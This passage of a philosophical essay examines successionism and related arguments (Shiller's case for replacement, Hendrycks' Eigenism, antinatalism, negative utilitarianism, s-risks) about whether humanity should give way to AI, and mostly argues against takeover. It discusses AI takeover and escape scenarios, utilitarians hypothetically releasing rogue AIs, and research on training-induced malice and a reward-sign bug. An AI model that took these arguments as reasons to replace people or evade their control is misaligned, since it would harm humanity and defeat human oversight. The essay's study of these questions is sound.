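Samuel's article describes the people Torres has in mind. She noticed that some guests at the symposium were transhumanists, who want to transform humans with technology, while others wanted descendants who would leave humanity behind. A biologist told her that people should ask AI to work out how to merge with us, then let it direct its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to make it through. Samuel rejects judging humanity from a cosmic viewpoint. She argues that value is always value to someone, and that we are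 valuable to ourselves.

### How many successionists there are

Nobody seems to know reliably how many people hold this view. Samuel says successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her main evidence is the symposium, which included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape US policy on AI. But it was an invitation-only event about a worthy successor, so it attracted people who liked the idea. A couple of dozen attendees went for drinks afterward, and some of them didn't call themselves successionists. Brad Carson, a former congressman, argued at the symposium for keeping AI as a tool, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

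Samuel also points to rich and powerful admirers of e/acc. Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the startup accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's computer company. The investment may only reflect an interest in more efficient computers. Altman told Verdon in a post, "you cannot outaccelerate me", but this sounds more like boasting than a statement of his beliefs.

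Other writers give impressions of how common these views are. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls the accelerationist attitude alarmingly common among leading researchers, and supports this with quotations from Page and Sutton. Chin and colleagues say that ideas about succession have gradually gained momentum, but they cite Samuel's article, so this isn't independent evidence. They also mention Way of the Future, an attempt in 2015 to start a religion that would worship an AI. *Why I am not a successionist* claims that a large part of the AI safety community would be happy for a sufficiently aligned AI to replace humanity. This is also an impression, but if it's right, successionism would be most common among the people trying hardest to prevent a takeover.

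On this evidence, successionists are probably a very small share of the public and a larger but unknown share of the people who build AI. Torres asserts that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want superintelligent AI to take over. That may be roughly right, but it isn't a poll result.

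## Does fairness to other minds require us to accept replacement?

Most public advocates of succession describe a future they find inspiring and say little about why anyone else should accept it. The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacement more carefully in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He starts from ordinary beliefs about what people owe future generations and concludes that once we can build beings whose lives are much better than ours, we should arrange our own extinction and leave them the planet.

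### Shiller's premises

The argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to fall in love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human vices and weaknesses.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
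4. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and would support better lives if they went to artificial beings.

Shiller doesn't want anyone to be killed or coerced. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, until the last humans lived out comfortable lives alongside their artificial "progeny". He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and accepts that people may have a right to go on having children. He claims only that replacing ourselves would be the decent thing to do. An AI that seized power against people's wishes would break his conditions, so his argument doesn't justify a takeover.

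He admits that he can't properly defend the first premise, and he thinks it's reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know whether an artificial mind was conscious. But a person who relies on this doubt hasn't explained what we should do if the minds are conscious, and she may have to decide if the science improves.

The second premise is harder to grant. Shiller points out that evolution shaped humans to survive, not to be happy, so we age, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly. He infers that a designer could do better. He may be right, but his inference assumes that engineers have solved alignment and much else. Companies train an AI rather than choosing its traits directly, and Anthropic's security incidents show that the result can still surprise developers.

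Shiller defends the third premise by comparing it with something most people believe. Suppose a country burns coal for cheap electricity, and people two centuries later suffer for it. A cleaner policy would have changed who met whom and when they had children, so those particular people would never have existed. They can't complain that the coal made them worse off, yet most of us still think burning it was wrong. Shiller argues that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. If so, it would also be wrong to fill the future with humans when we could fill it with happier beings.

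Another possible explanation of the coal case is that each generation owes a decent life to whoever comes next. That duty rules out leaving them a ruined climate but doesn't require finding the happiest possible successors. Shiller also argues that benefits must count because nearly every large policy does some harm in the far future, and we could hardly do anything if only the harms mattered. This shows that benefits count for something, but not that they count as much as harms.

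The principle also applies only when we would lose comparatively little, and Shiller mainly considers whether the last generation would be comfortable. A woman who writes poems in Welsh may care a great deal whether anyone will read them in 300 years. For her, the end of humanity would be a large loss even if she spent her old age among delightful machines. Shiller compares such attachments to bias in favour of one's own race or sex, but even if he is right about where they come from, giving them up would still be a loss.

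He raises and answers three objections. Some people think our flaws make life deeper. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whichever flaws improve a life, and that it would be an odd coincidence if humans already had the ideal number. Others would rather improve humans. He expects building new minds to be easier than repairing bodies that weren't made for repair, and he adds that even perfect humans would need a lot of farmland. Others value diversity. He replies that artificial beings could vary more than we do, and that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities.

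That last concession weakens his conclusion. If small human communities need so few resources, nobody needs to engineer our extinction, and the argument is about how to divide resources. Shiller acknowledges that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises.

### Equal interests and exchangeable lives

Shiller's comparison with racial bias is a charge of speciesism, the same charge Larry Page reportedly made against Elon Musk. The charge is partly fair, because if an AI could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it ran on chips.

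But giving equal weight to everyone's interests doesn't permit killing the less happy. Suppose a nurse looks after Ana, who is usually cheerful, and Boris, who is usually gloomy. Fairness means Boris's pain matters as much as Ana's. It doesn't allow the nurse to kill Boris and give his bed to someone more cheerful. Boris wants to live, and an impartial nurse has to take that into account.

Fairness could justify killing only if individuals were also exchangeable, so that a happier newcomer made up for the loss of somebody already here. In *Eigenism*, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) describes how a utilitarian AI that believed this about itself would be willing to give way to any other system that produced slightly more well-being.

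This premise has nothing to do with species. If it were true, it would also justify replacing gloomy humans with cheerful ones. Someone can therefore reject speciesism and still think it monstrous to replace one individual with another.

The usual objection to exchangeability is that the loss and the gain fall on different individuals. A man who has a painful operation so that he can walk again gets something for his pain, but he gets nothing if someone kills him to make room for a happier AI. And if the AI were never created, nobody would miss out. Utilitarians can answer that creating a miserable being seems bad, even though that being wouldn't otherwise exist, so creating a happy one should be good. This is a serious reply, and philosophers still disagree about it. But even if creating happy beings is good, it doesn't follow that it makes up for killing.

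Shiller doesn't want anyone to die early, so he needs only a weaker kind of exchangeability, between humans who might exist in the future and AIs who might exist instead. This is much easier to accept, because a couple who decide not to have a child don't wrong the child they would have had. The objection from separate lives is therefore a good answer to a violent takeover but not to Shiller's argument.

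### A billion humans or a trillion AIs

Suppose the Earth can support either a billion contented humans, each with a well-being of 10, or a trillion AIs, each with a well-being of 11. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for whoever lives it. Assume for now that the AIs are conscious.

A total utilitarian adds up the well-being and gets 10 billion for the humans and 11 trillion for the AIs, which is 1,100 times as much. Almost all of the difference comes from the number of AIs. If there were only a billion of them, their total would be 10% higher than the humans'. With a trillion, their total would be higher even if each had a well-being of 0.02. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

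On a view that counts only existing people, the AIs have no weight before anyone creates them. Killing the humans would then harm 10 billion people and benefit nobody who counts. But once a trillion AIs exist, they count too, and if only one group could survive, this view would favour the AIs. Someone who holds this view and wants humanity to last should therefore be very careful about which minds anyone creates. It is also hard to explain on this view why burning the coal was wrong, since the victims didn't exist yet.

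On a rights view, each human has a right not to be killed or ruled without consent, and other people's happiness doesn't override that right, however many of them there are. AIs with moral status would also have rights, so it would be wrong for humans to destroy them to save electricity.

| View | Killing the humans to make room for AIs | Humans freely choosing to have no more children | Both groups exist and only one can survive |
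|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Better, if nothing goes wrong | Better | Save the AIs |
| Only existing people count | Worse | Depends on what living people want | Save the AIs |
| Rights | Forbidden | Allowed | Neither may murder the other, but whom to rescue is open |

Even a total utilitarian has less reason to evict the humans than the first column suggests. Suppose AIs could build in space and use a hundred times the Earth's resources. Taking everything would produce 1,100 trillion units of well-being, while leaving the Earth to humans would produce about 1,089 trillion, or 99% as much. If seizing the Earth carried even a 2% risk of a war that destroyed everyone, sharing would be better. Bostrom and Shulman start from a shared world of this kind when they ask how society should treat digital minds in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023). But a total utilitarian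 who was certain of winning would still want the last 1%, so this argument protects humans less than a right would.

### Taking humanity's side

None of these views implies that replacement is wrong if living people are happy for humanity to dwindle away. In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams offers a reason to want humanity to continue. He thinks there is no cosmic point of view, so it makes no sense to say that we matter a lot or very little from one. Humans matter more *to us*, and he doesn't think we need a grander claim.

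Rescuers who hear that there are people in a burning building don't first ask how rational or self-aware they are. Williams thinks "it's a human being" is already a reason to help. He contrasts this with racism and sexism. When racists had to justify themselves, they usually made up claims about intelligence or character, whereas people who care about humans as humans don't seem to need any such claim. If a critic says that self-awareness is what matters, Williams asks why it should count and being human shouldn't. We value self-awareness too, but it has no cosmic importance either.

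The story about aliens that Tyler Cowen put to Peter Singer resembles one in Williams's essay. Williams's aliens are benevolent and far more experienced than we are at running peaceful societies. They propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams then supposes they decide that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Someone who rejects all loyalty to her species may find that she can't object, because her reluctance would seem to her like another selfish prejudice. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

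The philosopher Julian Savulescu replied to Williams that if "she's one of us" is a good enough reason when "us" means humans, a racist can say it is good enough when "us" means white people. Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have worked, not how they might work in an imaginary world. Grau adds that concern for humanity is at least as basic as anything we could use to justify it. This isn't a complete answer, since an attitude can be basic and still be unjust. Williams accepted that the contrast with racism doesn't rule out prejudice, and that group loyalty often comes with lies and violence.

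Loyalty to humanity is more defensible if there are limits on what it can justify. Grau claims only that being human can count morally, not that it outweighs everything else, and he finds the arguments for vegetarianism compelling. A Basque can work to keep her language alive without thinking that Spanish speakers have fewer rights. Similarly, people can decline to give up the planet without being entitled to torture AIs. This argument works well against Shiller, because refusing to create a being takes nothing away from anyone who exists. It works less well if AIs already exist and need what humans have.

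*Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that critics of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view any more than Williams does. A human who sides with animals or AIs is also judging from a human point of view. So a person can take humanity's side without being confused, but Williams hasn't shown that someone who takes the other side is confused, though he may have wanted to.

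### Blissful AIs and the people building them

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks some people at AI companies have taken the other side. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he charges that utilitarians there imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. In *Eigenism*, he describes how this could happen. These utilitarians might stand by while economic forces wear away human influence. If people resisted, some might even try to release rogue AIs to stop humans from settling the long-term future in their own favour.

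Barnett's near-neutrality about alignment in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is close to the views that worry Hendrycks, but it is very different from supporting the release of a rogue AI. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Michelle Hutchinson (2026) reports that people who prioritize the far future seem to worry less about extinction, compared with other AI risks, than they used to. Hendrycks could see this as a warning sign, but Hutchinson suggests more ordinary explanations, including more promising alignment research and concern about how the United States is governed.

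Several people answered Hendrycks in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. One said the movement was almost obsessed with preventing extinction, and complained that Hendrycks assumes impartiality is wrong because he dislikes where it leads, when slave owners would also have disliked where it led. That is a fair warning against trusting our reactions too much. Still, asking people to free those they have enslaved is different from asking them to let something kill them, because only the first asks them to stop wronging somebody.

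Another reply was that a misaligned superintelligence wouldn't maximize anyone's well-being, so somebody who wants blissful AIs would still have to solve alignment first. One person objected that a misaligned AI might happen to pursue its own well-being very effectively. It might, but a utilitarian would be foolish to count on it. Still, the need for alignment doesn't rule out later replacing humans with AIs that people design to be happy.

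Utilitarians can also say that AIs may not be conscious, but this helps little in the case of the billion humans. Conscious AIs would have 1,100 times as much well-being as the humans, so a total utilitarian who simply multiplies by probabilities would favour the AIs if the chance that they were conscious was above about 0.09%. Doubt about whether they would be *happy* matters more. If they were as likely to have a well-being of −11 as 11, their expected value would be zero.

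An AI without feelings might still matter morally. In their summary of an 80,000 Hours interview, Qureshi and Wiblin discuss the possibility that a being could matter because it is capable of autonomy, even if nothing could harm or benefit it. Such an AI might have a claim to be left alone, but it would add nothing to the total welfare that utilitarians want to maximize.

Moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about which moral theory is true, might also protect the humans. Suppose a woman gives total utilitarianism a 10% chance of being right and views that forbid killing the humans the other 90%. If she measured every theory's values on one scale and multiplied them by its probability, total utilitarianism could still decide the matter, since a tenth of 11 trillion is 1.1 trillion. If she gave each theory votes in proportion to her confidence in it, the humans would be safe. Moral uncertainty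 therefore protects people only if her method keeps the theory with the largest numbers from always winning.

### A formula that favours the familiar

Hendrycks would rather abandon impartiality. In *Eigenism*, he proposes that an agent should maximize:

S = Σ c × w

Here w is an individual's well-being, and c is how strongly that individual is connected to the agent. An egoist sets c at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for every being that can feel. Hendrycks wants something in between. He treats a person or a community as a pattern of information, such as memories, values and shared history, and c is the share of the pattern that each individual carries. When several individuals carry the same piece, its contribution to c is split among them.

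A small example shows how splitting the credit discourages replacement. Ten villagers each have a well-being of 10. Half of the village's pattern is general knowledge they all share, and the other half is private history, divided equally among them. Each villager therefore has a c of 0.1, and S is 10 × 0.1 × 10 = 10. Now 990 AIs arrive, each with a well-being of 1 and the general knowledge but none of the history. Total well-being rises from 100 to 1,090, but the AIs get 99% of the credit for the general knowledge, so S falls to about 5.5. If the AIs replace the villagers, the private history disappears and S drops to 0.5.

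The formula doesn't block every replacement. Replacing the villagers with AIs that had a well-being of 11 would give an S of 5.5, which is worse than 10, but AIs with a well-being of 30 would give an S of 15. If the villagers stayed alongside those AIs, S would be about 19.9, so Hendrycks could recommend sharing where there was room. Without enough room, replacing the villagers with AIs three times as happy would raise S, and Shiller has much happier AIs in mind.

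Hendrycks is more persuasive when he writes about public duties. He asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels euphoria thousands of times more intense than any human pleasure. Most people would say no, because the mayor is supposed to look after Chicago. But they can give that answer without accepting a formula for how much everybody matters.

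*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blog post, argues that the formula has worse implications than the one it avoids. Because the formula splits credit among copies, killing ten billion happy people without replacing them could be neutral if copies of them existed elsewhere. The post also objects to Hendrycks's use of the Repugnant Conclusion, because that concerns which of two worlds is better, not whether anyone may destroy one to create the other. Finally, it criticizes his illustrative estimates, which imply that a person should care about herself roughly 360 billion times as much as about a foreign stranger.

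Savulescu's objection to Williams is stronger here, because on this view similarity itself determines how much someone matters. Hendrycks says that shared race gives people only a negligible reason for concern, and the post argues that it should give them none. People who want to forbid killing humans to make room for happier AIs don't need to take the risk of tying moral concern to similarity. They can count an AI's pain as fully as a human's and still hold that nobody may kill a person to make room for someone happier.

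## Do misanthropy, antinatalism or concern about suffering lead to welcoming AI takeover?

Shiller would let humanity dwindle so that happier beings could have the planet. Other philosophers have suggested that it might be better if humans disappeared and nobody replaced them. Some are misanthropes in the philosophical sense, who make a negative moral judgment about humanity as a whole but can be fond of almost everyone they know. Others are antinatalists, who think it is wrong to create new people. Still others hold suffering-focused ethics, which prioritizes reducing suffering over creating happiness.

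People with these views need not welcome an AI takeover or be indifferent to one. A person can want there to be fewer humans without wanting anything to kill them, or want an empty planet but not one full of machines.

### A harmful species

In *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism*, the philosopher David Benatar (2015) claims that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that causes vast amounts of harm. A presumptive duty is one that holds unless a strong enough reason overrides it. He gives extensive evidence that humans are such a species, citing the harm they do to one another, to animals and to the environment. He concludes that we have a presumptive duty not to create new humans, and that there is very rarely, if ever, a good enough reason to override it.

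The weakest part of Benatar's argument is probably the claim that exceptions are so rare. A couple might reasonably expect their daughter to eat no meat and spend her life campaigning against factory farms, and the history of the whole species is weak evidence about her. But even if Benatar is right, his conclusion is about whether to have children, and it doesn't justify harming people who already exist.

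His argument doesn't support building a replacement either. It would be odd to forbid creating harmful animals but allow creating harmful machines, so an AI company with good reason to think its next system would do vast harm should have the same duty not to create it. A misanthrope who thinks humans are greedy and careless also has a special reason to worry about AI, because she should expect them to build it that way.

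Todd May (2018) argued in *Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?* that human extinction would be a tragedy and might also be a good thing. He meant a tragedy like those of Oedipus and King Lear, who do wrong but have our sympathy as they fall. Humans are wrecking ecosystems through climate change and population growth, and they breed huge numbers of animals for miserable lives on factory farms. May saw no reason to expect this to stop soon. If humans did nothing else, he thought, our extinction would simply be good. But the world would lose the art, science and sense of wonder that humans bring to it.

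To weigh the two sides, May asked how many people it would be worth sacrificing to save Shakespeare's works. He thought even one innocent person would be too many. If we wouldn't sacrifice one person for Shakespeare's works, we can hardly justify tormenting so many animals to preserve human culture, unless we think animals matter far less than people do.

The Shakespeare test is misleading, since people may refuse to kill someone for the plays because killing is wrong, however much the plays are worth. May also counted in humanity's favour only things that other animals can't do, which leaves out the ordinary happiness that billions of people get from things like eating breakfast and seeing friends. Current Affairs' *Against Human Extinction* (2018), a reply to May, asked why people shouldn't just stop destroying the world instead. May could answer that they show no sign of stopping, but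 that is a prediction that people can try to make false.

May didn't ask anyone to die. He pointed out that living people have a great deal to lose, while people who never exist lose nothing. He later wrote a book about extinction, which he introduces in *5 Vital, Moral Questions About Perpetuating the Human Race* with an example that is also about whether to create someone. He asks readers to imagine learning that a child they were thinking of having was destined to do irreparable harm.

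May's 2018 essay doesn't mention AI, and his argument is hard to extend to a takeover. An AI that closed the factory farms and left the forests alone might greatly benefit animals. But an AI that covered the land with power stations and data centres would destroy the habitats May wants to protect, and one that had picked up human habits might keep the farms running. Someone who agreed with May would need to know which kind of AI to expect. They would also have to count the deaths of living people, which May took care to keep out of his argument.

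The philosopher Ian James Kidd treats misanthropy as a verdict on humanity that people can respond to in several ways. Following Kant, he describes an Enemy of mankind, who wants to hurt people, and a Fugitive, who wants to get away from them. He adds an Activist, who tries to reform humanity, and a Quietist, who tries to live decently without much hope of changing anyone. Toby Svoboda, who also defends misanthropy, agrees that people can judge humanity harshly without wishing for its end.

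Only the Enemy has an obvious reason to welcome a takeover. An Activist might join an AI safety organization because she doesn't trust people to build AI unsupervised. The Quietist is a more realistic worry. She wouldn't help an AI seize power, but she might not do much to stop it. Psychologists, rather than philosophers, would have to find out which of these characters most misanthropes resemble.

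### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar's best-known argument would apply even if humans never hurt anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as philanthropic, because it focuses on the harm to the person who comes into existence. In a reply to his critics, Benatar bases it on four claims:

1. It is bad when there is pain.
2. It is good when there is pleasure.
3. It is good when there is no pain, even if nobody exists to enjoy its absence.
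4. When there is no pleasure, this is bad only if somebody exists who misses out on it.

Suppose we compare a world where Ada is born with one where she never exists.

| | Ada exists | Ada never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Bad | Its absence is good |
| Pleasure | Good | Its absence is not bad |

Never existing is clearly better in the first row. Benatar denies that existing is better in the second, even though "good" sounds better than "not bad". He imagines one man who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and another who would recover slowly but never falls ill. Quick recovery is good for the first man, but it doesn't make him better off than the second, who doesn't need it. Similarly, Benatar thinks pleasure is good for Ada once she exists but gives her no advantage over never having existed. He concludes that, because never existing is better on pain and no worse on pleasure, even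 a wonderful life with a single pinprick in it harms the person who lives it.

The asymmetry explains why most people think a couple shouldn't have a child who would live in agony, but few think a couple must have a child just because it would be happy. The comparison with illness is less convincing. Quick recovery is valuable only because being ill is bad, whereas listening to music can be good even for someone who was already perfectly content.

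The most natural objection to Benatar's argument is that the good things in many lives outweigh the pain. According to *Hooray for babies*, Benatar thinks this may help to assess a life somebody is already living, but can't justify starting one, because nobody would have missed the good things. Philosophy Now's *The Goodness of Existence* sets out a deeper objection, that coming into existence can't make a person worse off. Being worse off means being in a worse state than some alternative, and non-existence isn't a state a person can be in.

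Benatar replies that the absence of pain can be good even when nobody is there to appreciate it. According to a footnote by the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, quoted on the blog For the Love of Wisdom, Benatar told her he means it is good for the person who would have existed. But if Ada's absence can be good for her because she avoids pain, it is hard to see why it can't also be bad for her because she misses pleasure. He could say instead that a world without her pain is better without being better *for* anyone, but then a world without her pleasure would seem to be worse in the same way. Either way, the asymmetry needs more support than the four claims provide.

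Even if the argument for antinatalism works, Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, based on an interview with Benatar, describes its consequence as the voluntary extinction of the human race. Benatar distinguishes between a species that dies out because people stop having children and one that dies out because something kills its members. He thinks a life can be worth continuing even if it wasn't worth starting, much as a film can be too dull to be worth going to but not dull enough to walk out of. Killing people who have plans and want to live would harm them. An AI that killed everyone would therefore be doing something Benatar condemns.

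An antinatalist who cared only about outcomes might accept a takeover in which an AI killed nobody but prevented any more births, even though people wouldn't have chosen it and so it wouldn't be the voluntary extinction that Benatar's argument recommends. But she would also have to consider what the AI would do next. According to Farsight, Benatar holds that it is always immoral to bring sentient life into existence. On that view, an AI that went on to create a trillion sentient minds would commit the same wrong as human parents a trillion times.

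For Benatar, even the extremely happy new minds Shiller hopes for would be harmed by coming into existence if each felt a single pinprick. Both could accept the last humans growing old in comfort, but Benatar would want nobody to come after them. In a master's thesis, Visser (2018) uses antinatalism to argue against colonizing space, and the same reasoning would count against an AI that filled other planets with feeling creatures. An antinatalist could easily welcome a takeover only if the AI let people die out in peace, felt nothing, and never built anything that could feel.

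### Smart's ruler and Knutsson's reply

Negative utilitarianism is an especially strict kind of suffering-focused ethics that aims for as little suffering as possible. In its strong form, happiness doesn't count at all. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Using it would end all human suffering, so a negative utilitarian ruler apparently ought to do so. Smart thought this would be wicked. Knutsson (2019) recounts in *The world destruction argument* that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same objection against his own moral theory in 1955.

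Suppose the future would contain 100 units of happiness and 1 unit of suffering. A traditional utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness, gets 99, and wants the future to happen. A negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, and so prefers an empty future, which has none.

Knutsson, who is sympathetic to negative utilitarianism, replies that traditional utilitarianism has a similar problem. Suppose everyone alive has a total of 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and someone could painlessly kill them and replace them with beings who would have 150 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. A traditional utilitarian should approve, because happiness minus suffering would rise from 99 to 110. A negative utilitarian should object, because suffering would rise from 1 to 40. Knutsson concludes that traditional utilitarians can't use Smart's objection to show that their theory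 is better. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”*, even Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, grants that an objection to one theory has "little force" in choosing between the two if a parallel objection applies to the other.

Knutsson is right about this, but his point doesn't help a negative utilitarian answer someone who believes in rights. A believer in rights can say both theories are wrong because each would sometimes permit killing everyone.

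Knutsson also argues that ending life on Earth would be less of a loss than people think, because most animals fare terribly. He cites two experts who scored the welfare of American farm animals from −10 to 10. They gave caged hens −8 and −7, but one gave chickens raised for meat 3 and the other gave them −8. Even experts who can observe the animals may therefore disagree about whether their lives are good or bad.

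He goes further and says that positive experiences don't exist. When he looks back on what people would consider the high points of his life, he finds mainly relief, sometimes mixed with excitement about what to do next, and nothing he would call better than neutral. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and he isn't sure what more anyone can say. The claim is important to the argument because an empty world loses nothing if happiness isn't real. But most people will think they have been happy at least once.

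In practice, Knutsson thinks it is far from obvious that killing everyone would ever be the best way to reduce suffering. Wild animals would keep suffering, with no humans left who might one day help them, and new creatures that suffer could evolve. People who want to reduce suffering also have strong reasons to compromise with everybody else. But extinction would stop humans from spreading suffering into space. He doesn't try to settle which considerations are stronger.

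He argues that utilitarianism would still imply that killing everyone was right whenever it had the best results, even if a utilitarian trained herself never to consider killing anyone. She might do this on the grounds that people with firm rules usually do more good.

Other philosophers change the theory. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, to avoid a duty to end all sentient life. In another essay, Knutsson summarizes the basics of his moral view as reducing severe suffering and behaving well. Someone who lives by that has a good reason not to help destroy humanity, since doing so would be hard to describe as behaving well.

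### A crowded universe

Smart's ruler would leave a world without people, and someone who thinks of an AI takeover in the same way may expect it to end suffering. But an AI that seized power would still exist afterwards, and suffering could continue in machines. Knutsson quotes Torbjörn Tännsjö, a traditional utilitarian, who imagines a night sky in which every light is a blissful robot. If the robots were miserable instead, a negative utilitarian would consider the outcome terrible.

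Knutsson thinks extinction caused by AI differs from other kinds because an AI might expand beyond Earth to get more resources for its goals, and create vastly more sentient beings as it did so. He takes this as a reason for negative utilitarians not to want AI to end humanity.

An "s-risk" is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that such risks are comparable to extinction in severity and probability, and that superintelligence could either cause them or help prevent them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) points out that futures in which humans go extinct could differ greatly in how much suffering they contain.

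An AI could cause vast suffering without being cruel. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* compares the danger to slavery, where owners mostly wanted cheap labour and didn't care how it harmed the people they enslaved. An AI might run enormous numbers of worker programs that could suffer. To learn what alien civilizations are like, it might also simulate the evolution of life in such detail that the simulated animals felt hunger and fear. If two AIs with different goals came into conflict, one might threaten to create suffering because the other wanted to prevent it. Most of these dangers depend on whether a computer program can suffer, which philosophers still dispute.

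Even a small chance of a future with a lot of suffering could matter more than a large chance of an empty one. Suppose a woman who cares only about reducing suffering expects 100 units of it if humans stay in control. She thinks a takeover has a 90% chance of leaving a universe with no suffering and a 10% chance of producing 2,000 units. The takeover's expected suffering is 200 units, so she should oppose it even though it would probably end all suffering. If the bad outcome contained only 500 units, the expected suffering would be 50 units, and the takeover would be better by her standards.

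### Tomasik's made-up numbers

Humans who kept control might also fill the universe with suffering minds. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in 2014, Tomasik, who cares mainly about preventing suffering, tried to compare the two possibilities by making up a number for each source of suffering. In the table, a "human-inspired" AI is one that pursues human values, and negative numbers represent suffering.

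| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worker programs and other parts of the AI that suffer | −20 | −30 |
| Scientific experiments and simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Wild animals and simulations of nature | – | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake, such as violent games | – | −100 |
| Sadists with powerful computers | – | −15 |
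| Unforeseen ways to enlarge the universe or run far more computation | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik expects humans to be kinder than a typical uncontrolled AI, so he gives them a lower figure for painful experiments. But humans are also more sadistic, and more likely to want a universe full of complicated minds. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips might need very little conscious thought once it had built its factories.

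On these figures, the human-inspired future is about 9% worse, but the difference means very little because the estimates have what Tomasik calls "huge error bars". Changing one estimate can shift a total by more than that difference. If the uncontrolled AI wanted to minimize something, such as cancer, it might try to shrink the universe instead of enlarging it. Tomasik suggests that the −100 might then become +50, which would bring the AI's total to −60. If humans never discovered the unforeseen ways to reduce suffering, their total would fall to −278.2.

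The two columns also fit current AI poorly, because a system trained on human writing might escape control yet share some of humanity's kindness and some of its taste for violent games. Tomasik's table is still a useful list of what someone would have to estimate before concluding that a takeover would reduce suffering.

### When almost right is worse

People who want a wonderful future often hope that an almost aligned AI will at least keep some human values. For someone who wants to prevent suffering, such an AI could be worse than a completely misaligned one. A paperclip maximizer has no particular reason to create minds, but an AI that has almost learned human values might create trillions of them and get something wrong that makes them suffer.

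In an essay for his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik describes an AI that tries to create as many happy minds as possible but slightly misunderstands happiness, and fills the galaxies with minds that have severe mental illnesses. He also imagines a mistake that makes an AI minimize what it should have maximized. People make similar mistakes. During the 2016 American election, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign called a fraudulent email "legitimate" when he meant to write "illegitimate", and hackers got into the campaign chairman's account. A meaningless reply would have been safer. DiGiovanni mentions that OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as many of them as possible.

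Tomasik worries that teaching an AI to care about suffering could backfire, and he illustrates this with a calculation. If the future will contain a millionth of the suffering it could, teaching an AI to care about suffering could remove at most that millionth. But if the AI's goal were reversed, it would create as much suffering as possible, so even a two-in-a-million chance of reversal would outweigh the benefit. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic, and says he has no settled view on whether concern about suffering does more harm than good.

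Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. There can be no near miss if nobody tries to give AI human values, or if researchers succeed perfectly. Companies have already started trying, but we don't know whether they have done enough for the risk to be falling. He adds that near misses might not be worse overall, because a slightly misaligned AI might at least be averse to torture, while a paperclip maximizer would not be.

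DiGiovanni's view of alignment is similarly mixed. Alignment could prevent an uncontrolled AI from using suffering minds as tools, and give people time to think before they settle space. But it could also put a powerful technology in the hands of a sadistic dictator, or make near misses more likely. Ordinary people might also spread life through space without doing much about the suffering in it. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* makes the related argument that AI aligned with present values could lock in society's moral mistakes. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be "robustly positive" for reducing s-risks, meaning reliably good across the plausible scenarios. This is a much weaker claim than that alignment work does harm or that people should welcome a takeover.

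Someone who accepts DiGiovanni's view may have a reason to do less of the usual alignment work, but she isn't complacent if she puts the same effort into preventing the worst outcomes. *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) recommends a "fail-safe" approach of identifying the futures we least want and steering away from them, because this may be much easier than getting everything right. For example, if an AI escaped human control, Tomasik would much rather its goal were to minimize something than to maximize something.

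The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes such work. Its researchers study why training a language model on narrow examples of bad behaviour can make it broadly malicious, and which kinds of training might make an AI spiteful. They are also drafting policies that would encourage AIs to bargain in ways that leave no side worse off and make catastrophic conflict less likely. The Center acknowledges that its projects could make things worse, and hopes to hire someone to help determine when they would be safe to carry out.

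## Does distrust of humans lead to handing over power by choice?

Few misanthropes or antinatalists have a reason to want an AI to seize power. Supporters of a voluntary handover don't want that either, but they think people might one day be wise to give power to an AI they trust. The idea comes from people who work on AI safety, many of whom fear a takeover, and it reached a much wider public in November 2026.

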